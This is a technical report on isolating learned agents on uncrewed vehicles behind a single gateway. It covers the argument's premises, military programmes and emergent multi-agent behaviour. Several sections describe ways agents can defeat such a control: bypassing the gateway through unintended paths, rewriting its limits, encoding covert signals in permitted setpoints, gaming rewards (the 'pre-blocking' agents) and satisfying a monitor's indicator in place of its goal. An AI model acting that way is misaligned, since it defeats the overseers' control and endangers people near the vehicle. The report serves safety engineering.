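# Isolating a network of learned agents from a vehicle's controls with a single communications gateway

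## The isolation argument and its assumptions

An uncrewed vehicle can carry several learned agents, programs that choose actions using rules acquired in training rather than written by an engineer. Agents that exchange information or affect one another's choices form an agent network, which can show emergent behaviour that nobody specified for any single agent. One proposed safeguard lets the agents coordinate freely but puts a single component, the gateway, between all of them and the control side. The control side consists of the computers, networks and motors that keep the vehicle stable and move it. Every message to it must pass through the gateway, which drops whatever its rules do not allow.

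Some of the clearest examples of agent networks on vehicles come from military cyber defence. A vehicle under electronic attack may have no radio link and no specialist on board, so its defensive software has to act alone. In *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems*, Theron, Kott and colleagues (2018) describe a NATO research group's plan for learning agents that work in swarms and reorganise themselves as circumstances change. They expect emergent behaviour and tend to welcome it, because it may disrupt enemy malware. The group's architecture document, *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture. Release 2.0* (2018), considers a single vehicle, vessel or drone, and states that nobody can guarantee that an agent's actions will preserve the functions and data of the friendly computers around it. Cambridge Consultants' *Pioneering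 AI cyberattack response for the UK military* describes a proof of concept, trained in simulation, in which several agents jointly choose a vehicle's response to an attack. The firm gives the example of choosing whether to stop or drive on.

Testing each agent separately does not show whether the group is safe. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) calls a property compositional if a system has it whenever every agent in the system has it. Safety need not be compositional, because groups of agents often behave in ways that nobody could predict from one agent in isolation. The paper also treats a whole system of agents as one bigger agent. The isolation argument does something similar in hardware. It places a boundary around the entire network and controls what crosses it, without assuming anything about what happens inside.

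### An example vehicle

For example, a small uncrewed multicopter that inspects power lines might have five learned agents running on one of its computers. One plans the route, one finds obstacles in the camera image, one manages the battery, one manages the radio, and one looks for intruders on the network. Other computers run conventional controllers, which follow rules that engineers wrote and can analyse. A gateway sits on the link between the agents and the controllers.

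Apart from the gateway, the layout is ordinary. In a typical larger system built on PX4, an open-source autopilot, a flight controller keeps the aircraft stable while a "companion" computer, usually running Linux, handles computer vision and other advanced functions. A fast serial or network link connects the two.

A sensor measures something about the vehicle or its surroundings. According to PX4's *Basic Concepts*, the autopilot needs at least a gyroscope, an accelerometer, a compass and a barometer, and uses them to work out the aircraft's orientation, height and motion. A controller compares that measured state with a target, called the setpoint, and computes a correction. An actuator, such as a motor, control surface or brake, turns the correction into force. The vehicle network is the wiring and message formats that connect these parts.

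Controllers usually come in layers. If the route agent sends a position setpoint, a position controller turns the distance still to cover into a desired velocity, a velocity controller turns that into a desired acceleration, and further loops work out the thrust and the motor speeds. Commands can also enter lower down. PX4's *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)*, the manual page for flight under an external computer, allows a position setpoint *p\** to arrive together with a velocity setpoint *v\**. The velocity controller then receives

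C(*p\**, *p*) + *v\**,

where *p* is the measured position and C is the position controller. The further down the stack a command enters, the fewer conventional controllers stand between the agents and the motors.

The argument also depends on distinguishing a fault from its propagation. If the battery agent overestimates the remaining charge, that is a fault in one part. The fault propagates when the route agent uses the wrong figure to plan a longer leg, and it reaches the control side when the gateway passes a setpoint too far away for the aircraft to get home. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) say in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* that a fault-tolerant design should both exclude unreliable outputs and stop faults from spreading. A gateway can limit how far the consequences of the wrong battery estimate spread, but it can't correct the estimate.

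Emergent behaviour does not quite fit this vocabulary, because all five agents may work exactly as trained while the network as a whole sends something harmful, with no faulty part to find. This hardly matters for a gateway, which acts on the message whatever its cause. It matters more for other safeguards. The patent text *System and method for managing autonomous entities through apoptosis* lists emergent behaviour among the events that affect whether an agent keeps its "stay-alive" signal, so something has to recognise emergent behaviour as it happens. Theron and colleagues place safety inside the agents, which should call a human supervisor, enter a fail-safe mode or, as a last resort, destroy themselves. This works only if agents whose behaviour is in doubt still carry out these steps as intended.

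### The argument in four premises

1. The gateway is the only route by which the agent network can influence the control side.
2. The agents cannot alter the gateway or its rules.
3. The gateway passes only a known, limited set of messages.
4. The control side keeps the vehicle safe under every permitted message, in any order, and under silence.

Conclusion: whatever the agents do among themselves, the vehicle stays within its safety limits.

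If the gateway is the only route, its rules stay fixed, and those rules let through only permitted messages, then the control side can receive only a sequence of permitted messages from the agents, with gaps. Premise 4 covers every such sequence, so the conclusion follows. The proof doesn't depend on any facts about the agents, so it holds for any number of them and still holds if someone retrains them.

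Premise 4 is hard to establish because it covers every sequence. Engineers have to show that the aircraft stays safe even under sequences that no sensible planner would send, in whatever wind and with whatever sensor errors the design allows for. A smaller M makes this easier but leaves the agents less to do. If M is empty, the safety claim is trivial, but the agents serve no purpose. Much of the difficulty in a real design is therefore finding how large M can be while engineers can still establish premise 4.

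The conclusion also covers only safety limits, such as a maximum speed, a minimum distance from obstacles, or an area the aircraft must not leave. A multicopter may stay within all these limits while circling the wrong pylon.

No published source seems to set out the single-gateway argument explicitly as an answer to emergent behaviour. The four premises are a reconstruction from designs and guidance that each supply part of the argument. The design of Nesti and colleagues comes closest. They treat AI components as untrustworthy by definition and put them in one of two isolated virtual machines (software-defined computers that share a chip). Their first test system, a motor-driven pendulum, satisfies premise 1 because the AI's machine can reach hardware in the control loop only through the other, safe machine. The design also meets much of premise 2, because security monitoring runs outside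 the AI's machine, where malicious software inside that machine can't reach it. However, they were addressing unreliable neural networks and cyberattacks, not coordination among agents.

Premise 3 has precedents in road vehicles and in office software. The American trucking body NMFTA (2026) describes a gateway between a "trustworthy" domain, where the vehicle's control systems operate, and an "untrustworthy" one. Many vehicles already contain gateways, but NMFTA knew of no earlier public and comprehensive cybersecurity requirements for such a device. For software agents that work across organisations, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends monitored channels, with a whitelist of permitted traffic as one way to build them. Premise 4 has a precedent in runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches a complex controller while it runs and overrides it when it risks breaching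 a safety limit.

### What happens when a premise fails

Ground-station traffic can easily create a second route to the flight controller. In PX4 systems with a companion computer, messages between the aircraft and its operators usually travel through that computer. Suppose the builders of the inspection aircraft put the gateway on the cable that carries setpoints, and leave a separate cable for operator commands, which the companion computer forwards. An agent that can write to the forwarding software can then send the flight controller commands that appear to come from the operator. These commands bypass the gateway, even if the gateway has no faults. Packt's *Domain separation and filtering* reports a related problem in cars, where designs with several gateways easily end up with unintended paths into parts of the network that need high integrity. It recommends central gateways for that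 reason. Even a layout without unintended paths may leave covert channels open, such as messages hidden inside innocent-looking ones. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) holds that partitioned networks and sandboxes can limit the damage from compromised agents, but that neither these nor strict authentication guarantees against such channels.

Suppose the second cable is disconnected, but the gateway stores its speed limit as an adjustable parameter and accepts parameter changes from either side. This design is plausible, since PX4's telemetry link lets operators tune an autopilot's parameters in flight. Training has rewarded the agents for quick inspections, and one of them, without malice, sends a message that raises the limit from 5 to 15 metres per second. Every later command still satisfies the gateway's rules, but premise 2 no longer holds because an agent has changed those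 rules.

Premise 3 fails if the gateway checks only that a message is well formed. The PX4 manual lists message types that set thrust and torque, or the outputs of individual motors, and warns that these bypass all of the autopilot's internal control loops. In a motor message, the value "not a number" maps to disarmed, the state in which a motor has no power. If the engineers established safety for position setpoints, their proof relies on the control loops that a motor message bypasses. The proof therefore doesn't cover a valid message that disarms a motor while the aircraft is 40 metres up.

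Suppose all of this is repaired, and M contains only position setpoints inside an approved area. The agents can still send a permitted point on one side of a power line and then a permitted point on the other. The straight path between them goes through the wire, and the aircraft will fly into it unless the control side knows the wire is there. Premise 4 has to quantify over sequences because the harm here comes from the order of the messages. A single message can also have an unexpected effect. On fixed-wing aircraft, PX4 expects certain bits in a position message to specify the type of setpoint, and if the sender leaves them unset, the aircraft flies in what the manual calls a "flower-like pattern".

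The loss of messages needs separate treatment. The PX4 autopilot requires a "proof of life" signal from the external computer at least twice a second. If the rate drops below that, the autopilot waits for a configurable time and then lands or takes some other preset action. Landing is sensible over a field but much less so over a motorway. When the external computer uses ROS 2, a common robotics framework, the proof of life and the setpoint are separate messages, and the aircraft needs the setpoint only once to hold a position. A small program could therefore keep sending proof of life long after the route agent has crashed, and the autopilot could not detect the crash.

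Nesti and colleagues' work shows how premise 4 can hold in every test and still lack a proof. Their monitor switches control of the pendulum to a simple backup controller when the pendulum's state leaves a region from which the backup can certainly recover. But one bad command from the neural network could, in principle, move the pendulum from inside that region to a state beyond recovery before the monitor's next check. To rule this out, the monitor would have to predict the state one step ahead. They omitted the prediction because time and computing resources were limited and their estimate of the region was cautious. The problem never occurred in their extensive experiments, but they still advise designers to allow for it. Omitting the prediction seems reasonable for a pendulum on a bench, but the argument for an aircraft requires a guarantee that this failure cannot happen.

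### The Security Agent of 2004

Something like a gateway for an aircraft run by agents appeared in NASA work as early as 2004. The work treated an uncrewed aircraft as a complex adaptive system, one whose many parts adjust to one another and to their surroundings, and divided its functions among agents. A wheel-control agent, for instance, would handle taxiing, brakes and steering on the runway, and in flight would do little more than check for errors. The hope was that self-organisation and self-healing might emerge, so that such aircraft would not need rigid global control.

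According to the same work, a neural network inside a control system might settle on a false solution and produce wrong output, which could make the aircraft unstable. Conditions outside the controller's design range could have the same effect, or worse. As a remedy, the work proposed wrapping the whole architecture in a framework overseen by a "Security Agent", through which commands would pass to the aircraft.

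The project's later demonstration was much smaller in scope. It used FlightGear, a flight simulator, whose server accepted commands over the internet from three computers. One computer sent the correct heading, 360 degrees. Another changed it to 20 degrees and the last to 180, and the simulated aircraft followed each command in turn. The project then placed the Security Agent, a Java program, between the computers and the server, and only commands that contained a code word got through. The code word stood in for encryption, passwords or any similar method.

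The demonstration tested only whether a command carried the code word, not whether it was safe to carry out. A command to turn to 180 degrees would have passed as readily as the correct heading if it had the code word attached. This check is a reasonable defence against a stranger on the internet, but not against the danger that prompted the proposal, which was a neural network producing wrong output. Such a network is still an authorised part of the aircraft, so its commands would carry the code word too.

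## How a network of learned agents comes to act in unplanned ways

The NASA proposal responded to the danger that a single neural network might produce wrong output. When several learned agents share a vehicle, harmful output can also come from the way they affect one another. Engineers have to tell these cases apart before they can repair anything. One workable test is to record a flight and then replay each agent's inputs to it separately.

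An ordinary bug is a departure from what the engineers specified. If the battery agent's software reads millivolts as volts, correcting one line fixes it. In a single agent's error, the software runs as designed but the agent chooses badly. If the replay shows the obstacle agent reporting clear air where the camera image contains a wire, for example, that agent needs retraining. In emergent behaviour, every agent passes the replay, yet the aircraft does something nobody planned. The replay is an imperfect test because it requires a standard for judging each agent's choices, and some of those choices make sense only in light of what the other agents were doing.

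### Agents that adapt to one another

Suppose the inspection multicopter's battery agent reports the true charge *c* minus a safety margin *m*. The route agent has learned to add a correction *g*, and it plans to land when *c* − *m* + *g* reaches zero. The aircraft therefore lands with *m* − *g* percentage points of charge left. The battery agent's reward is highest when the aircraft lands with 20 points left, while the route agent's is highest at 10 because a longer flight covers more pylons.

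Both agents keep learning between flights, starting from *m* = 20 and *g* = 0. The route agent raises *g* to 10, the battery agent responds by raising *m* to 30, and the route agent then raises *g* to 20. No pair of values satisfies both rewards, so *m* and *g* keep rising. The aircraft still lands with 10 to 20 points in reserve, so nothing looks wrong from outside. When *m* is 40 and *g* is 30, a technician installs a new battery agent that reports the true charge. The route agent still adds its 30 points, so the battery runs out in flight.

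The usual convergence proofs for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, assume that the environment responds to actions according to fixed probabilities. This assumption fails when several agents learn together, because each agent is part of the others' environment and changes its behavior as it learns.

### Rewards met in unintended ways

A single agent can find an unintended way to earn its reward, but in a network the effects spread to other agents. If the intruder-detection agent loses points for every successful intrusion and none for lost messages, it scores best by refusing all radio traffic. The radio agent, training alongside it, then never has a working link. No setting it tries changes its reward, so it learns nothing. Engineers who later correct the intruder-detection agent will still need to train the radio agent.

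### Signals carried by actions

Agents can also communicate without sending each other messages. Suppose position setpoints have a resolution of 1 centimetre, but the inspection only requires the aircraft to stay within a band 16 centimetres wide. The route agent can then choose among 16 equally useful values along each axis, and its choice can carry log₂ 16 = 4 bits per axis. If the autopilot reports the current setpoint back to all the agents, the others can read those bits. Training may produce such a code whenever coordination is rewarded, even if nobody designed it.

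This signal passes through the gateway as a permitted message and returns as ordinary telemetry. Disconnecting the agents from one another would not stop it. Rounding setpoints to 16 centimetres would remove these bits, but the order and timing of waypoints can carry other bits.

Some designers deliberately give agents a communication channel and let them learn how to use it during training. *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2025) applies this idea to agents that cooperate to defend computer networks. An engineer could log every message between such agents and still not know what the messages mean.

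### Feedback loops and synchronised choices

A weak radio signal leads the radio agent to raise its transmitting power. The extra drain leads the battery agent to ask for a shorter route, and the route agent obliges by flying low behind a ridge, where the signal is weaker still. Say that a loss of 1 decibel comes back around this loop as a further loss of *k* decibels. For *k* below 1, the total loss is

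1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*),

which is 2 decibels when *k* = 0.5. When *k* = 1.2, the tenth return alone is about 6 decibels, and the losses keep growing until something reaches its limit. Since *k* is the product of three agents' responses, engineers who test the agents singly may find three moderate responses and miss that their product exceeds 1.

Redundancy, a common safeguard, is less effective when agents' choices are synchronised. Kott, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense*, suggest running agents redundantly, for example with three implementations that vote on the next action. If each is wrong 1 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. If all three learned the same errors from the same simulator, the majority is wrong 1 time in 100, as often as a single agent. The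 error rate of a real vote presumably falls between these two, and engineers can't determine it by testing each agent separately.

### Roles nobody assigned

Unplanned coordination can also be useful. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (Miles, Farmer and colleagues, 2024) summarises an experiment on a simulated ship's control system whose critical subsystems were propulsion and chilled water. The defending agents could contain an infection, remove it or restore the affected machine. The agents trained against one attack that moved at random and another that used knowledge of the system.

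Groups of agents did much better than single agents, which rarely won. The defenders still developed winning strategies over 95 per cent of the time when only 75 per cent of alerts reached them. They could also learn successful policies when each defensive action had only a 50 per cent chance of working. In one pair, the first agent came to specialise in containment and the second in removing infections, a division of labour the researchers describe as emergent.

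This kind of order creates a dependency, however. If the agent that handles containment fails, its partner may have little practice at it, even though both had the same actions available. A specification would not show this weakness, because nobody specified the roles. This is becoming a practical question, as Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025) reports that the engineering firm BMT was working with the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory to deploy the approach on a realistic stand-in for a Royal Navy ship's control system.

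### Co-Decyber and the diverted convoy

Co-Decyber, which Cambridge Consultants built under the same British research programme, puts learned agents on a road vehicle's network. Cheah, Stone and colleagues, in *Towards autonomous cyber-defence*, a paper they presented in October 2024, start from a tree that maps possible attacks and the defences against them. They then give each defence to its own learned agent. There are five types of these low-level agents:

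- ACL, for "access control list", blocks a particular sender's messages to a module or stops that sender from publishing on a given topic.
- ISOLATE switches a module's network port off or on.
- FIREWALL blocks traffic from one address, either entirely or to a chosen destination.
- POWER cuts the electricity to any module.
- NAV_RESET clears the internal state of the navigation module.

Each low-level agent is a neural network that receives alerts from an intrusion detector. For every action *a* available in situation *s*, it estimates *Q*ₛ(*a*), the expected future reward after taking that action, with later rewards counting for less. It picks the action with the highest estimate. A second output predicts the total reward at the end of the scenario.

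A layer of aggregation agents above the low-level agents takes their outputs as input and chooses between the proposed actions. The agents attached to one vehicle module, such as navigation or satellite positioning, form a node, and nodes can communicate with one another. Cheah and colleagues rejected a flat network of equals because information from other agents would have arrived one time step late, and an agent might already have taken a bad action without it. The agents would also have had to train as one fixed team, whereas the hierarchy lets engineers reuse a low-level agent in another node without retraining it.

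The simulated vehicles form a military convoy carrying cargo from a rear base to a forward one. A person drives the leader, and an automated system makes the follower take the same path. The modules on each vehicle exchange data by publishing messages on shared topics. In the attack, a malicious insider hijacks one module and publishes false positions, which divert the leader and therefore the rest of the convoy.

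In the harder version of the scenario, the navigation module has a noise filter that rejects any position too far from its current estimate. The filter is realistic and normally helpful, but once false data have moved the estimate away from the true position, it is likely to reject genuine positions. Blocking the attacker is then not enough, and a second agent also has to reset the navigation module.

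#### Training

A vehicle earns 5 points for arriving on time with its cargo, 4 for arriving late with it, 2 for arriving without it and nothing for failing to arrive. Cheah and colleagues call these numbers arbitrary for now. They based the rewards on the mission's outcome partly because a defence can succeed technically and still ruin the mission, for instance if excessive security processing blocks essential messages.

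Training alternated between two phases. The agents first acted in the simulator without learning, and their logs went into a database. The developers then selected from the logs to train improved versions. To stop agents from relying too heavily on one another, the team trained each one alongside many versions of the others. The scenarios became harder in stages. They began with a false fire alarm, moved on to false positions, first without the filter and then with it, and ended with attacks from several modules.

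The attacker followed a script with random variations in its timing and location. Cheah and colleagues decided against a learning attacker, partly because two systems learning against each other might specialise in beating each other or exploit the simulation in unexpected ways. Using a scripted attacker makes training more manageable, but it does not show how the agents would perform against an opponent that adapts to them. Training was also hard to get right. The team tried 50 random samples from 288 combinations of parameters, and it was not unusual for only one to give good results.

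One of the first behaviours that all the agents learned was "pre-blocking", which meant disabling or blocking a module before anything had happened. The attack then could not succeed, the other agents had nothing to learn from, and the process ended with agents that did nothing. This was a valid solution because the reward did not penalise switching equipment off. The blocking satisfied the reward in an unintended way, and the inaction that followed was an effect of the network, since it came from the other agents adapting to a world without attacks.

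The team rebalanced the training data, changed the learning settings and let agents observe which modules were already isolated. They also planned to add a reward for keeping the vehicle's systems available. That last change seems the most direct, since the others don't add a penalty for disabling a module.

#### Results

Nodes with a single agent (ISOLATE, POWER, ACL or FIREWALL) scored the full 5 points for one vehicle in every run. In the cooperation test, an ISOLATE agent in one node and a NAV_RESET agent in another recovered the vehicle when the attack came from the media module or from one of the two positioning modules. When it came from the other positioning module, ISOLATE cut off the distance sensor instead, and the vehicle scored zero. By the replay test, this is a single agent's error, and it might be dangerous on a truck that is following another.

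The successful runs show less coordination than the design suggests. The NAV_RESET agent reset the navigation module regardless of its input. A reset achieves little before the attacker is isolated, but an agent that always resets will also do so afterwards. The scoring is also lenient, because it averages the highest single-step reward from each run. The results show that separate learned agents can repair a fault that needs two actions in order, but they are weaker evidence of what such agents do when they have to negotiate.

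Co-Decyber has no gateway between its agents and the vehicle's controls, and its actions would be hard to put behind one. If an agent cuts the power to a positioning module, the controls lose an input without receiving any message, so a gateway that checks commands would have nothing to check. Premise 1 therefore has to cover electrical power and sensor data as well as commands. Cheah and colleagues recognise a related danger, that a defence might filter out engine control messages. They also planned to add slowing down and braking as recovery actions, partly to learn how the framework works with the underlying vehicle controls. According to Frazer-Nash, by early 2025 the simulation covered attacks on communication between vehicles, and early talks had begun about moving the agents to a digital twin, a detailed software copy of a vehicle.

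### What the NATO architecture asks for

Co-Decyber's designers fixed in advance which agents coordinate which. The NATO group's *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture. Release 2.0* does not specify this. It describes a centralised layout, in which a master agent commands simple clients, and a distributed one, in which self-organising agents negotiate their tasks as equals. The distributed layout has no single point of failure, and agents cut off from the rest can keep protecting their part of the vehicle, but communication and coordination are more complicated. The document lists as a major open question what the collective intelligence of a swarm of complete agents is and how it emerges.

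Theron and colleagues welcome emergent behaviour, but they also require the group as a whole to be safe, trustworthy and reliable. Tests of the individual agents cannot establish that, and one of the research challenges listed in the reference architecture is how to validate a swarm's results before declaring the swarm fit for service. The architecture's roadmap puts the agents' collaboration and trustworthiness in a third phase, after about five years of other work.

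Several of the architecture's requirements conflict with a gateway. The agents must be able to observe and influence every computer they protect, including those in the sensors and actuators, and must interact with them in real time. These requirements are sound, because any of those computers may contain malware. But a gateway that blocked the agents from the actuators would violate them, and letting the agents through would give up much of the isolation.

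The document limits destructive actions, such as deleting software, to the computer the agent runs on. This helps only if that computer is not on the control side. In the document's worked example of an attack on a parked vehicle, one agent runs in the vehicle management system, which on an uncrewed vehicle includes the autopilot. The agents end the attack by isolating their systems from the control buses. If the vehicle were travelling at speed, isolating those systems would need a very different safety argument, and the architecture assigns other monitoring functions to detect abnormal physical behaviour.

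The architecture also calls for agents to communicate with each other as covertly as possible, so that malware can't find them. This secrecy makes the agents harder for their own engineers to monitor too.

In their report on a workshop that the same NATO group held in 2017, Kott and colleagues suggest a firmer separation for vehicles with weapons. The vehicle would have two tiers, with the lethal equipment physically out of reach of even a rogue agent. Machine learning would control only the non-lethal tier, and conventional software or a person would control the lethal tier. The proposal concerns weapons, but the same reasoning would apply equally to brakes or flight controls. The agents would no longer be able to defend the separated equipment from malware.

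### Steering emergence from within

Engineers in organic computing, a research field that developed largely in Germany in the 2000s, expect systems of many parts to organise themselves, and they add a feedback loop to keep the result acceptable. An observer collects data from the parts, computes indicators of their collective behaviour and may predict how that behaviour will change. A controller compares the indicators with goals set by people. If the indicators diverge from the goals, the controller changes the parts' local rules, communication links or surroundings. The parts normally make their own decisions, and they should keep working, perhaps less well, if the observer and controller fail.

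On the multicopter, an observer might notice the battery margin and the route correction rising together. The controller could then freeze both agents' learning or give them a shared target for the landing reserve, but a gateway could not do either.

In the AICA architecture, each agent monitors the effects of its own plan and should revise the plan if it finds warning signs. But the document describing the architecture leaves updating plans during execution to later research, partly because agents would have to negotiate.

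One indicator from organic computing treats emergence as a fall in entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of choices is. If an agent chooses action *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

Choices spread evenly over four actions have an entropy of 2 bits. If the shares later become 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. The drop of about 1.76 bits measures the order that has appeared. The observer must describe the system at the same level of detail before and after, because merging four actions into two categories would lower the entropy without any change in behaviour.

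Entropy falls when agents all learn to avoid a power line, but also when they all learn to ignore it, so a fall does not distinguish good order from bad. The result also depends on whether the observer measures the agents separately or together. Two agents that each spread their choices evenly over four actions have 2 bits of entropy each, and their joint entropy is 4 bits if they choose independently. If they start always choosing the same action as each other, each still has 2 bits but the joint entropy falls to 2, so an observer that examines them one at a time misses the change.

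A gateway can miss this coordination for the same reason. If only one of the two agents sends commands to the control side, the gateway receives an even spread over four actions both before and after the agents start to coordinate. Measuring entropy at the gateway would not help, because the coordination shows only in how the two agents' actions relate. An observer with access to both agents could detect it, but the number of observations needed grows quickly with the number of agents. Five agents with four actions each have 4⁵ = 1,024 joint combinations, and estimating how often each occurs takes many observations. Co-Decyber's agents make 10 decisions a second, so even 100 observations would take 10 seconds, in which an aircraft flying at 5 metres per second covers 50 metres.

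The isolation argument doesn't require the gateway to detect emergence, since premise 4 is supposed to hold whatever the agents do. An observer may still give useful warning of a failing mission, or of a drift like the one in the battery example, even when the gateway permits every message. However, a controller that can change the agents' rules would give an attacker who compromised it power over the agents. And if the agents can influence what the observer measures, training may teach them to satisfy the indicator instead of the goal it is meant to track.

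## Where the agents sit and what they may command

Premise 4 requires the control side to stay safe under every permitted message. The difficulty of showing this depends on where designers place the agents, because their position determines which messages they must send to be useful. In order of increasing authority, agents can advise a person, send setpoints to a conventional controller, filter the messages other components exchange, or command the actuators directly.

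| Placement | What the gateway can still prevent | What it must let through | If the agents fall silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to a person | Every message from the agents to the control side | Measurements for the agents, and the person's own commands | The person carries on without advice |
| Setpoints | Actuator commands, parameter changes, targets outside fixed limits | Any target inside the limits that the mission may need | The controller holds the last target or lands |
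| Filtering | Commands that the agents write themselves | The agents' decisions to block other components' messages | Everything passes or nothing does, depending on the design |
| Direct actuator commands | Values outside an actuator's range, or changes that are too fast | A steady stream of values that can turn or tip the vehicle | A backup controller has to take over almost at once |

A vehicle can mix these placements. On the inspection multicopter, the route agent might send setpoints while the battery agent only advises the operator. The battery agent can still bring the aircraft home early by reporting a low charge to the route agent. Because agents influence one another, the network as a whole has at least as much authority as its most powerful member.

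### Advice to a person

If the agents only advise, the gateway can block everything they send towards the control side. The agents are still useful because a person can act on their advice. The gateway only needs to pass measurements from the control side to the agents.

When the agents only advise an operator, their output can still reach the control side through that person. For example, if the battery agent reports enough charge for two more pylons and the operator accepts the suggestion with one tap, the control side receives a valid operator command whose content came from an agent. The gateway's rules should therefore apply to these commands too. Otherwise, moving the agents into an advisory role would give them a way around the speed and area limits.

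People are a useful check only when they have time and some independent information. An aircraft flying at 5 metres per second travels 20 metres in the 4 seconds an operator takes to respond, so advising the operator can't replace obstacle avoidance. A military vehicle that has lost its radio link may have nobody to advise.

An agent can also give advice after a flight. The US Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit that experiments with them, wants to ask a large language model what an aircraft's software did at a given moment and why. A gateway could keep that language model completely separate from the aircraft, but its explanations, which could be plausible but wrong, would still affect which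 software people trust and how they change it.

### Setpoints to a conventional controller

An agent that sends setpoints leaves the fast balancing of the vehicle to conventional controllers. The gateway can then refuse all motor commands and parameter changes, and any target outside an approved area or above a speed limit. But it has to pass any target the mission might need. For the multicopter, this includes points a few metres from live wires, because an inspection from much further away would be of little use.

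The CCA programme divides the work similarly. Its Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard, separates flight autonomy software from mission autonomy software. Flight autonomy, which the aircraft's manufacturer supplies, keeps the aircraft flying safely. Mission autonomy, which can come from another company, plans how to carry out a person's orders and directs the flight autonomy accordingly. In the isolation argument's terms, mission autonomy would sit with the agents and flight autonomy on the control side.

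The match is approximate. Singsit (2026) reports in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* that the Air Force gave no details of the autonomy software it used in its October 2026 test. It is therefore unclear how much of that software is learned, or whether it contains several agents.

#### What the flights showed

In February 2026, Collins Aerospace's mission software, Sidekick, flew the YFQ-42A, a jet from General Atomics. An operator on the ground switched the software on and sent it commands for more than four hours, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026).

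On 24 February a competing aircraft, Anduril's YFQ-44A, switched mission software in flight. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, the aircraft took off and flew to a chosen point, where Shield AI's Hivemind software took over for a series of tests. Anduril's software, Lattice, then repeated the tests before the aircraft landed. Stassis (2026) reports in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that in October the pilot of an F-22 fighter gave a YFQ-44A high-level directives, which its onboard software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

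These flights are good evidence that the mission software is interchangeable. This helps gateway designers, because a gateway can check only messages whose format and meaning its engineers know, and a standard interface defines both. The February swap also showed that an aircraft can switch mission programs without landing, but the test team planned the switch and chose its timing. A mission program crashing in the middle of a hard turn would be a much more demanding test.

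#### What nobody has published

The public accounts of these flights describe no test in which the mission software sent harmful or senseless commands, and report no results on how the flight software would handle them. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* presents the February flights as proof that mission software can be independent of a particular airframe. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the standard's public page, lists portability, competition between suppliers and lower costs among its aims. Neither page claims the separate goal of containing unexpected behaviour.

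Jensen compared the early flights to training a student pilot, asking, for example, whether the software could stay in its assigned space and avoid other aircraft. Under the isolation argument, the control side would keep the aircraft in its assigned space whichever program was acting as pilot. His questions suggest that the Air Force relies at least partly on the mission software for this, although the aircraft may also have separate safeguards.

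The Department of the Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), a set of slides, uses the phrase "strong isolation" about the Agile Mission Suite Government Reference Architecture (AMS GRA), not A-GRA. AMS GRA covers mission systems such as sensors and the computers that process their data, and the phrase refers to isolation between flight-critical and mission-critical components. On the A-GRA slide, the Air Force makes a weaker claim, that the architecture "minimizes airworthiness impacts" when it deploys something new.

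Smith (2026), in *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*, reports that both architectures separate mission software from safety-critical flight systems. This probably describes the design fairly, but separation is weaker than isolation. Two programs made by different companies can still share a processor, or one may carry out the other's commands without checking them.

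Air & Space Forces Magazine also reports that suppliers can update their mission software without worrying about the aircraft's safety, because the flight software is settled and the interface is standard. This amounts to assuming premise 4, even for commands that no earlier version of the mission software sent.

The assumption will matter more as updates become more frequent. In June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts for both aircraft, while six other companies were to compete on autonomy software (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). Shield AI expects the Air Force eventually to fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day (UA.News, *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*). One night leaves little time to test a new version, so the safety case would have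 to rely mostly on the flight software.

That software can fail too. On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot miscalculation involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company's president told Aviation Week that the autopilot was a new design. A perfect gateway would not have prevented this crash, because the fault was on the control side. Engineers have to verify a conventional controller before they can rely on it to support premise 4.

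On 26 October 2026, several CCA flew in formation and practised joint tactics under Hivemind, the closest the programme has come to an agent network. Shield AI did not give the number of aircraft. The agents in such a network are spread over several vehicles, which is a problem if each gateway protects only one. If two gateways each let their own aircraft fly to the same point, the aircraft may collide even though each setpoint is safe on its own. To prevent this, each gateway would need the other aircraft's position from a source that the agents can't alter.

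### Filtering other components' messages

A filtering agent decides which messages reach their destination, as Co-Decyber's ACL and FIREWALL agents do. Unlike an agent that sends setpoints, it never writes a command, but it can still stop a car from braking by blocking the brake message.

Researchers tested a learned agent that filters messages on PASTA, Toyota's Portable Automotive Security Testbed with Adaptability. The testbed has three vehicle computers and a gateway, which communicate over a controller area network (CAN), the shared wiring on which a car's computers broadcast short messages. Software simulates the car's motion. The researchers placed the agent between the gateway and the chassis computer, which sends out the driver's accelerator, brake and steering inputs. The agent allowed or blocked each message from the chassis computer, while messages to that computer bypassed the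 agent.

The agent's input was an image of the last 100 messages, with one row for each. Each row showed the message's type, its data, how much the data had changed, and the time since the previous message of that type. The researchers trained the agent by reinforcement learning on about 17 hours of recorded traffic, to which they added false messages. Any message the agent blocked disappeared from the image, so one mistake could affect the evidence for its next decisions.

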